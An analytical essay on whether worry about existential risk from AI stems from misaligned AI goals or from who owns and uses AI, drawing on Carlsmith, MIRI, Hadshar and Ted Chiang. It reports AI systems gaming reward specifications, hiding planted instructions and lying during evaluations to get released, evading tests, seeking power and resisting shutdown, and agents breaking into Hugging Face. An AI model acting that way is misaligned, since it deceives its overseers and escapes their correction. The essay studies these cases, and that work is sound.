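# What motivates concern about existential risk from AI: misaligned goals, or who controls AI and how it is used

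## The two explanations and how evidence could separate them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its own future. Concern about this risk predates most of the technology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, voiced forms of it. For a long time it remained a concern of individual researchers. By the time Hadshar (2023) reviewed the arguments in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, hundreds of experts had signed a public statement about extinction, and politicians had also started discussing the risk.

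Some people who worry about existential risk from AI fear systems that pursue goals nobody wanted. Others fear the companies, governments and individuals who own AI and decide how to use it. These are two explanations of what motivates the concern, and they compete at least in part. Whether the concern is justified is a separate question, because people can have poor reasons to fear a real danger, or sensible reasons to fear one that isn't real.

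### Existential risk, misalignment and control

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. He reserved the term for dangers that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, but an empire that nobody could ever bring down would. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page on a site for AI safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an example. The definition therefore leaves both explanations open, since AI with bad goals and AI with bad owners could each, in principle, produce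 an existential catastrophe.

Misalignment concern is the worry that AI systems themselves will act on wrong goals, whoever owns them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrow technical definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want and misaligned if it pursues something else. In a scenario from Bostrom's paper, someone gives a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. Nobody in the scenario is greedy or cruel, and the result would be the same if an army, a university or a charity owned the machine.

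Control concern is the worry about who commands AI and what they use it for, even if it does exactly what they ask. In a scenario also from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, a few people hold a monopoly, or close to one, on aligned AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They use it to take power in secret, or to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. If the AI can also protect them from every later challenge, the loss is permanent, which makes the catastrophe existential.

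The line between the two concerns depends on how broadly one defines misalignment, and some official definitions are very broad. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces a definition from the MIT AI Risk Repository that also covers conflict with "ethical standards". Read literally, these definitions make a dictator's obedient AI misaligned because it conflicts with what society wants, so the control concern becomes part of the misalignment concern, although the Repository does have a separate entry for the centralization of power. To keep the two concerns distinct, "misaligned" here always means that a system's goals differ from what its makers and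 users intended.

### Two meanings of "control"

"Control" of AI can refer to who gives it orders or to whether anyone can steer or stop it. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell used both meanings in a sentence quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

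Less careful wording doesn't separate the two explanations. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI "under human control". A respondent who fears rogue machines would agree, and so would one who wants elected officials rather than a handful of executives to make the decisions. The phrase technically even covers an AI system that obeys a single tyrant, though few respondents can have meant that.

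Specialists have the same trouble. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even people who write at length about losing control of AI often fail to say what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is relative to a person or group, so one group can have it while another has lost it. By that definition, a human dictator with obedient AI has gained control and the citizens have lost it.

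From here on, "control concern" refers only to command. "Loss of control" means that humans can no longer steer or stop AI systems, and it is part of the misalignment concern. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar boundary when they describe systems "outside of anyone's control". Somebody might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape all human oversight, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free. This case is hard to classify because humans would lose control through a human decision that the system carried out faithfully. Bengio and colleagues treat it separately from misalignment, which they describe as the more common worry.

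The concern about control has at least three parts. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help. Power concentration is lasting dominance by a few companies, states or people. Deployment for profit is more ordinary, with firms using AI wherever it is profitable without intending to hurt anyone or seize power. For example, a Minnesota truck driver told the AP that he expects driverless trucks to take his job.

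Surveys often measure one of these and report it as another. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. This finding is about misuse, so it doesn't show that the public fears corporate power. Addressing one of these problems can even make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to three licensed companies, for example, would make it harder for terrorists to use but much easier for a company to monopolize.

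### What it means to "motivate" a worry

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers distinguish between reasons that favour an action, considerations on which a person acts, and reasons that merely explain what the person did. The article also points out that somebody can have two reasons for an action and act on only one. A man might vacuum early in the morning knowing that he will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but only one of these reasons may have motivated him.

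The article deals with actions, so its distinctions need some adapting to apply to worry, which is a state of mind. The question "What motivates concern about AI?" can be about three things: what a person says the worry is about, the deciding reason without which they would drop it, or its psychological or social cause, such as an anxious temperament, a frightening film or friends who constantly talk about AI.

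The stated object of a person's worry, the reason that decides it, and its cause can all differ. An engineer might say that she fears misaligned AI, then stop worrying when a public body takes over all the AI companies, even though nothing technical has changed. She said her worry was about misalignment, but the deciding reason was who owned the companies. The cause may have been that everyone in her office was reading the same book. None of this makes her wrong about the danger.

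Most of the available evidence concerns what people say worries them, and they leave a good deal unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used an ensemble of language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Among guests who were pessimistic about existential risk, the most common mechanism was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, which appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. This is some evidence for the misalignment explanation. But for 76% of all the conclusions in the collection, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise that the researchers had to infer. They also warn that what speakers say may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions, and they make no claim about why anyone argues as they do.

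One part of their method does apply to deciding reasons. For each disagreement between two speakers, Koçak and colleagues asked whether settling some other disagreement would resolve it, and if so, they classed it as derivative. The same test can be applied to one person's concerns by asking whether they would still fear extinction from AI if the question of who owns it were settled.

### The mixed position

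Many people hold a view that fits both explanations. They think a misaligned AI will do the damage, and that somebody will build it because of competitive pressure from rivals and investors to build and release AI before anyone knows it is safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a recent version of the argument about states. They argue that a contest between the United States and China to build human-level AI first creates three dangers: the other side might win, the contest might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. The third danger arises because racing invites a "race to the bottom" on safety practices. The same race therefore raises concern both about who controls AI, since a rival might win, and about misaligned goals, since humanity might lose control.

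The commercial version is similar. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Businesses that install AI also face pressure to skimp on safeguards, such as limits on what a system may access. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also cites pressure from shareholders and investors, which stock market listings could increase.

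People who worry about both misaligned goals and how AI is developed can weigh the two very differently. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if today's companies keep racing, and at 15% if a single public laboratory does the work without rushing. Another person puts the chances at 20% and 2%. Both would tell an interviewer that they fear misaligned AI built in a hurry, but their main reasons differ. The first person attributes only a quarter of the danger to the race, and most of it to the difficulty of giving any AI system the right goals. The second attributes nine-tenths of the danger to the race.

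### Five tests

Evidence can separate the explanations only where they predict different things. There are at least five places to look.

| Test | If misaligned goals drive the worry | If ownership and use drive the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Change the owner, keep the goals uncertain | Worry stays high even under a trusted owner | Worry falls sharply |
| Guarantee the goals, keep the owner | Worry falls sharply | Worry stays, or grows |
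| Look at which policies worried people support | Limits on every developer, trusted ones included | Limits on who may own AI and what they may do with it |
| See which events raise worry | AI systems acting against instructions | Owners using obedient AI in alarming ways |
| See whether worry tracks distrust of companies | Weak link | Strong link |

Guaranteeing the AI's goals probably separates the two explanations best, because they can predict opposite changes in worry. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people cannot use a powerful AI system to set up a dictatorship if the system does not do what they want. A guarantee of alignment therefore removes the danger that AI seizes power by itself, but it also gives the system's owners a far more dependable tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inescapable, since some ways of aligning AI need not make misuse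 easier, so the table also allows for worry to stay the same.

Changing the owner gives a less clear result, because somebody who holds the mixed position also expects the danger to shrink under a trusted owner, who would presumably take more time over safety. To get a clear answer, a researcher has to ask about a trusted owner who builds just as fast. The two changes together are more informative than either one. If the worry almost disappears under either change, that suggests the strong form of the mixed position, where bad incentives and bad goals are each necessary for the disaster. If it shrinks somewhat under both, that suggests the person has two separate fears. If it does not change at all, it may have little to do with incentives or goals, and it makes sense to look for a psychological or social cause. Both tests are limited because people are not especially good at predicting how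 they would feel in a hypothetical world.

Data on policies, events and distrust already exist, but each kind of evidence has a confound. A halt to all AI development would protect against both rogue machines and ambitious owners, so support for a halt is little evidence of which danger a person fears. Support is more informative when a policy reduces one danger and increases the other. Giving powerful AI to as many people as possible, for instance, breaks up a monopoly but multiplies the number of systems that could go wrong. People who fear misaligned goals should oppose this, while those who fear concentrated power might welcome it. Those who fear misuse should strongly oppose it, which is another reason to consider these two concerns about control separately.

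Events that make people more worried about AI tend to involve both a system that did something nobody asked for and a company that released it. Whether people blame the system or the company is better evidence of what motivates their concern than the fact that they became more worried.

A correlation between distrust of AI companies and fear of extinction could mean that distrust produces the fear, that people expect careless companies to build misaligned AI, or that gloomy people distrust companies and expect disasters in general. A science teacher in Utah complained to the AP that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want", which fits the first two readings equally well. Finding that people who trust the companies fear extinction just as much as people who don't would be more informative, because it would count strongly against the control explanation.

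### Why general worry is a poor guide to extinction worry

Much of the polling on AI measures attitudes to the technology as a whole. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote the truck driver as saying that jobs are his "No. 1 concern". It is right to count him as worried about AI, but his answer doesn't show whether he is worried about extinction.

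Asking people why they worry about AI in general can be badly misleading about why some of them worry about existential risk. Suppose 80 people in a survey worry about AI. Sixty-five of them worry about jobs, scams or cheating at school. The other 15 worry about extinction, and all of them fear misaligned goals. A pollster who asks all 80 why they worry will find that more than four-fifths point to something people do with AI, and may well conclude that people who fear AI mainly fear its users. That would be false for all 15 people who worry about extinction. With different numbers, the error could just as easily go the other way, if many people disliked chatbots for being unreliable and a few expected a permanent dictatorship.

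To find out why people worry about extinction from AI, a researcher has to identify those who do and ask them how they expect the catastrophe to happen. The questions need careful wording because, as Axios points out, "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society to others. Two respondents who give the same answer may therefore have different outcomes in mind, as well as different causes.

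## The argument from misaligned goals, tested with the owner held fixed

People who expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe usually rely on some version of an argument that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out premise by premise. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, regards this as the "core argument" behind much of the concern about misaligned AI. He gave each premise a probability, so a reader can change one premise at a time and see how much of the danger depends on commercial pressure and how much on the AI's goals.

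### From useful AI to a permanent loss of power

The argument is about AI systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They also have a good enough model of the world to work out what would happen if they had more computing power, or if people tried to turn them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but fails the third condition because it models only the game.

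Developers may be unable to give such a system the goals they intend. They often train it on a stand-in for what they want, such as a score or a human rating, and the system can do well on the stand-in without doing what they want. In one case Carlsmith describes, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along the route of a boat race learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, which learned from human feedback how to grasp an object, moved its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it was holding something.

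Even a perfect measure of success might not give a system the intended goal, because training selects for good performance, whatever goal produces it. Suppose a system learns to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. Its goal may be to find exits or to find green arrows, and its behaviour will look the same until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans now use birth control.

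*The Problem*, an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes the difficulty of aligning AI to developers "growing" modern systems instead of designing them. Engineers choose a learning algorithm, which builds a network that they do not really understand. More intelligence would not necessarily fix this, because a clever system might know exactly what its developers want and still pursue something else, just as an employee can understand the company's mission and care only about the salary.

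Carlsmith then argues that a capable system with a wrong goal will usually have a reason to seek power, whatever the goal is. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any plan, and so does staying switched on. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of things that serve nearly every goal includes self-preservation, resources, better technology and protection against having one's goals changed. MIRI gives the example of an AI system with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way or tries to shut the system down is an obstacle to that goal, even if the system hates no one and has no survival instinct.

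A small-scale example comes from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nevertheless learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked a ramp in their room before the seekers could get to it. The experiment shows that control over resources is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether training could prevent the behaviour, because the world was very simple and nobody was trying to discourage the agents from taking objects.

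Sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that intelligent beings don't have to be conquerors, and that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to get power. Most people will not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI system might be able to gain power with similarly little effort. He takes more seriously the possibility that training could produce systems that never consider plans to gain power, even when their goals are wrong in other ways. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and thinks it is one of the places where the whole argument is most likely to mislead.

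Many AI failures would be harmful without threatening humanity. A system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly send electricity to only one of two towns during a storm, and engineers could then correct it. They would have much more trouble with a system that resisted correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable system that seeks power could copy itself, behave well during tests and work against the people trying to stop it. If enough systems did this, or one did it well enough, humans could lose power permanently.

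### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith condensed these steps into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns of the table are illustrations and do not come from him.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Illustration: less competition | Illustration: alignment solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
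| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to release | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | Does not arise |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 40% | Does not arise |
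| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | Does not arise |
| **All six together** | **About 5%** | **About 2%** | **0%** |

The total in the first column is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.051. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on any particular total. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Multiplying a chain of premises may also make the danger look too small. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks it might be more natural to see catastrophe as something that could happen in many ways than as something that requires a series of things to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises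 a similar concern that the framing may lead readers to low estimates. Carlsmith calls the total a lower bound, since AI could cause this kind of catastrophe even if some premises were false. These are good reasons to distrust the 5%, and the table is more useful for comparing what happens when different premises change.

### Less competition, or better goals

Premises 2 and 4 depend most on competitive pressure. Premise 2 is about the incentive to build these systems, and Carlsmith defines "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, he would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would happily pay for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, companies might build AI with dangerous properties only because that is the cheapest way to get something useful.

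Premise 4 requires somebody to release a system that later seeks power. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the profit and everyone shares the damage. When a company cuts back on safety to keep up with its rivals, it gives them a reason to do the same, which can lead to further cuts. As more companies and governments become able to build these systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be careless.

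He also imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. These chimpanzees will work for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine. They can also win elections and make somebody a billion dollars. People who refuse to use them start losing to people who do. Before long the chimpanzees have influence all over the world, although everyone knew from the start that this was risky.

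Suppose a treaty or a public monopoly removed much of this pressure, lowering the probability of premise 2 to 50% and of premise 4 to 40%. The total would then be 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 2%. On these numbers, competition is responsible for about three-fifths of the risk, so anyone who accepted them would have good reason to worry about the race between AI companies.

Now suppose that competition is as fierce as before but developers have solved alignment. Aligned systems cost no more to build than misaligned ones and work just as well, and everybody builds them. Premise 3 is then false and the total is zero, even though the same companies own the AI and are just as eager for profit. This result depends on everybody building aligned systems. If aligning a system made it slower or more expensive, a disadvantage that researchers call an "alignment tax", some companies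 might not do it, and competition would be dangerous again.

A 0% probability for premise 2 would also remove the danger entirely, because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, but ending commercial competition would not lower it to zero. Carlsmith expects usefulness to be the main reason people build AI that plans, and a public health agency would also like a system that can run experiments. His list of motives for releasing a risky system includes curing diseases, prestige and the thrill of discovery, as well as profit and the need to keep up with a competitor.

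Carlsmith's own figures allow a rough estimate of what would remain. In a shorter version of the argument, he leaves out premise 2 and lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35%, because a flawed system is less tempting to release when nobody has a strong incentive to build it. If there is an 80% chance of strong incentives, the probability of premise 3 without them has to be about 15%, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The 15% is approximate because he was working with round numbers, but it is well above zero. Removing competition would therefore weaken the argument, perhaps a lot, but would not defeat it as removing misalignment would.

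The zero applies only to misaligned AI. Carlsmith deliberately excluded scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so showing how likely those are would take a separate argument.

### The version in which the builder makes no difference

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) goes further than Carlsmith and makes the owner irrelevant. Its central claim is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, with techniques and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The claim depends on the builders' methods and knowledge, so it applies to a well-intentioned charity as much as to a greedy company.

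MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. An estimate that high leaves very little room for the owner's character to matter. MIRI also says developers are "extremely far" from being able to make wishes and have a superintelligence carry them out. If that's right, a malicious owner might be no worse than a kind one, because the superintelligence would be no more likely to carry out the malicious owner's wishes.

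Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conduct of AI companies alongside the technical evidence, and MIRI complains that laboratories are not approaching alignment seriously. But putting a more responsible company in charge would help only if that company found an alignment method that works, or didn't build superintelligence until somebody had found one.

The policies they recommend fit this reading. *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development. Either concern could lead someone to support a ban, but what they would accept in exchange is more revealing. On the same website, they agree that their plan means limiting how many advanced AI chips individuals may own, and they are not very troubled by the power this gives governments, which can already ban dangerous technology. A person who mainly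 feared concentrated power would probably hesitate here. They also call the question "Aligned to whom?", which is close to the center of the control concern, thorny, and say that development must stop whatever the answer is.

Many people who worry about misaligned AI still care who builds it. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own company or country to build it. Members of this camp presumably think a trusted builder would reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, at least while the methods stay the same.

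### The evidence in 2023 and since

Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found much better support for some parts of the argument than for others. The evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals was strong, and included a collection of more than 70 examples. One was a health-care screening system that went into use in 2019. It used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, who had less access to care, the screening system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

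There was weaker evidence that AI systems acquire wrong goals when their training seems to reward the right thing. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It may have had the wrong goal, or it may have had no goal and just followed a rule of thumb. Researchers could not see inside it to find out.

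Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments that AI systems may seek power, and mathematical proofs that, under certain assumptions, most goals favour keeping one's options open. She found no real-world examples. Language models sometimes produced text expressing a desire for power or a wish to avoid being shut down, but they may only have been imitating their training data. She concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive", and that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it did not exist.

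Most of the clear examples of AI systems exploiting their goals came from toy environments. This limits what they can show about catastrophe but makes them useful for separating the effects of goals from those of ownership. Carlsmith mentions an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating until it was over. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved another way around it. Ofria had no customers, no shareholders and no reason to rush a product to market. Competitive pressure may explain why somebody releases a system that behaves like this, but the behaviour can arise without it.

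The evidence on deception and unauthorised action has grown since 2023. MIRI cites a January 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid them during evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that its developers would release it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. The Anthropic researchers planted the instructions themselves, so their study is better evidence that a model can hide a bad goal than that it will develop one.

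In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, examples no longer had to come from toy environments, which makes premise 4 easier to believe, even though the damage from the break-in was nowhere near a trillion dollars. Premise 5 still rests mostly on extrapolation, because it requires a failure from which humanity never recovers, and people discovered this break-in and were able to investigate it.

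### Whether the argument causes the worry

Even if an argument for worrying about misaligned AI is sound, it may not be why people worry. If most of them became frightened before they came across Carlsmith's six premises, or never came across them, we would learn nothing about what motivates them from the calculation above.

If misaligned goals explain the worry, then guaranteeing an AI's goals should reduce it even if the owner stays the same. Carlsmith says he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. He also says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably align AI with what its designers intend. That is very close to guaranteeing the AI's goals while leaving the owner in place, so his answer fits the prediction. He does not say his worry would disappear, so he may also have a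 smaller concern about who gives the orders.

Hadshar's interviews point in the same direction. Several of the six researchers said that empirical evidence was only a small part of why they were concerned about misaligned power-seeking, and that they gave conceptual arguments more weight. One guessed at a split of 60% to 40%, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". The argument seems to matter a good deal to these researchers. But all six worked on existential risk from AI and none were sceptics, so they were especially likely to have been persuaded by it.

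Social causes may influence even Carlsmith's concern, and the argument explains what he is worried about much better than how worried he is. He says the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom are concerned about it. He expects this to affect his judgement in ways that have nothing to do with the truth and are hard to correct. His estimate also varied tenfold with his mood and what he had recently been thinking about.

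The objection is far stronger for everyone else. It is unclear how many AI researchers know these arguments well, let alone how many members of the public. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks this is a mistake, because the power of the technology would be dangerous even if no AI went rogue. If he is right about how these people reason, they think misaligned AI is the only way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and when they reject that possibility, they do not start worrying about AI's owners instead.

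This gives some support to the misalignment explanation, but Nielsen offers it as an observation in a talk, and it is about people who are not worried. Those who are worried may have become so for different reasons. A person who has never heard of instrumental convergence can fear that AI will end humanity because they don't trust the people who run AI companies.

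## The argument that fear of AI is fear of capitalism

In December 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay for BuzzFeed, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, about why rich technologists were afraid of superintelligent AI. His main example was Elon Musk, who had described a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought most people would find this absurd, but he suggested that technologists took it seriously because they had seen their own companies behave like this. A start-up also aims to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

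He said more broadly in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Klein (2023) returned to the remark in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, complaining that people kept asking what AI could do instead of how it would be used and who would decide. The book *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) takes the remark as a starting point. It also appears in Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

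Chiang explained different fears in 2017 and 2021. The 2017 essay is about billionaires who imagine a machine that behaves as they do. In the 2021 interview he was talking about people who expect companies to use technology against them, which is much closer to concern about who controls AI. Blix and Glimmer also noticed that the explanation has to cover different fears. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has called AI an existential risk and has also funded companies that make AI weapons. He is far more likely to use the technology against others than to suffer from it, so if Chiang is right, Schmidt and a union member must fear different things.

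People who say that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism can mean at least three things. Some mean that people project onto AI what they know about profit-seeking firms. Some mean that corporations already are powerful systems with misaligned goals. Others mean that talk of extinction is marketing that distracts from the harm AI does now. Each claim could be true even if the others were false. Chiang accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

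### Projection

In their first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, Blix and Glimmer explain how projection might work. Machines have no wills, but a machine that belongs to a company has to earn money, so it can seem to want something. For example, an oil well is a tool that can extract oil, but it must extract oil if it is also an investment. Now that language models talk, people can't help imagining a mind behind the words. When they wonder what this mind might want, they imagine a will to profit, because the only autonomous technology they have experienced is the kind that has to earn money.

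In a well-known story, an AI system turns the whole Earth into paper clips. Blix and Glimmer think the story is really about production for limitless profit, and that the people who tell it wrongly blame superintelligence. They call their theory a "suspicion", although the description of *Why We Fear AI* on Blix's website presents it as a bold assertion.

A resemblance between an imaginary AI system and a corporation is weak evidence that one inspired the other. To show that people who worry about AI are projecting, somebody would have to study what they thought of companies before they started worrying, and whether their fear changes when their opinion of companies does. Chiang's essay has no evidence of this sort.

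The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He argued that anyone who looks for resemblances like this can find them. He jokingly explained black holes as projection by physicists, saying that superstar scientists such as Einstein help their departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, so they imagined stars that suck up everything around them. Alexander is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. For example, if a woman thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then discover that the husband is abusing them.

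Alexander also pointed out that the worry did not start in Silicon Valley. He credited the original theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Villarreal (2025) makes a similar point from the left in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review of Blix and Glimmer's book. He traces the movement to socially isolated teenagers on internet forums and complains that the book never takes their arguments seriously.

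This history counts against Chiang's version, in which technology billionaires see themselves in AI. It is weaker evidence against Blix and Glimmer's version, because professors and teenagers live under capitalism too. But nearly everyone who has written about AI has lived under capitalism, so it is hard to test their version by comparing these people with others who haven't.

In a passage Villarreal quotes, Blix and Glimmer compare robots that stow goods on shelves in an Amazon warehouse with a system that watches human workers do it. Stowing is the more complex task, but they think the surveillance system is the one that reminds people of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. They explain this by saying that people high up in a hierarchy dread being treated like people at the bottom. Villarreal doubts that surveillance systems are more frightening, and refers readers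 to the comments under videos of Boston Dynamics' robots. He thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for anything. Internet comments are a poor sample, but a researcher could easily show people both machines and ask which is more frightening.

Even a successful study would explain why people believe AI is dangerous without showing that they are wrong. Chiang therefore needs separate arguments that the danger isn't real. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes one, against the idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. In the 2017 essay, he also argues that superintelligence is such a vague notion that it could just as well be a kind genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving obscure theorems. The mathematician example weakens his argument, because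 the superintelligent machine that turns the solar system into a calculator in Bostrom's scenario is only trying to solve a mathematical problem.

### Corporations as misaligned systems

Chiang used to find it odd that the AI systems in these stories were clever enough to solve problems no human could, but never considered whether their plan was a good idea. Then he decided that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are presumably capable of such insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it and encourages them to let the market decide what "good" means. Speaking to Crockett (2025) in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he also asked why big companies act so much worse than most of their employees do, and doubted that solving a maths problem could fix this.

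This claim is about companies, so supporting it doesn't require studying anyone's fears. Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, gives the example of ExxonMobil, which had discovered by 1977 that its product caused global warming. The company lied to the public about this while building its oil platforms higher.

Whether ExxonMobil is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. It conflicted with the public good, which is the standard Chiang uses, but it presumably did roughly what its shareholders wanted. In the narrow sense of "misaligned", such a company is an obedient system with bad owners, so it illustrates the concern about who controls AI. Blix and Glimmer take the analogy further, arguing that no chief executive is free to stop pursuing profit because the company would quickly replace anyone who tried. On this view, even the people at the top do not control the system, and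 the analogy is about loss of control. Villarreal thinks Blix and Glimmer sometimes exaggerate. When competition between capitalists is not too strong, they can decide together whether to invest, and he believes that in recent decades they have often chosen not to.

The analogy may also support the misalignment concern rather than replace it. Alexander agrees with Chiang that corporations and superintelligent AI would resemble each other, because both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what humans value. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, he says, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might be in a similar position. Alexander compares Chiang's reasoning to arguing that fusion power plants will never exist because they resemble stars, which are the real fusion power plants.

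That seems logically right to me, so the analogy needs more evidence to suggest that fear of AI is misplaced.

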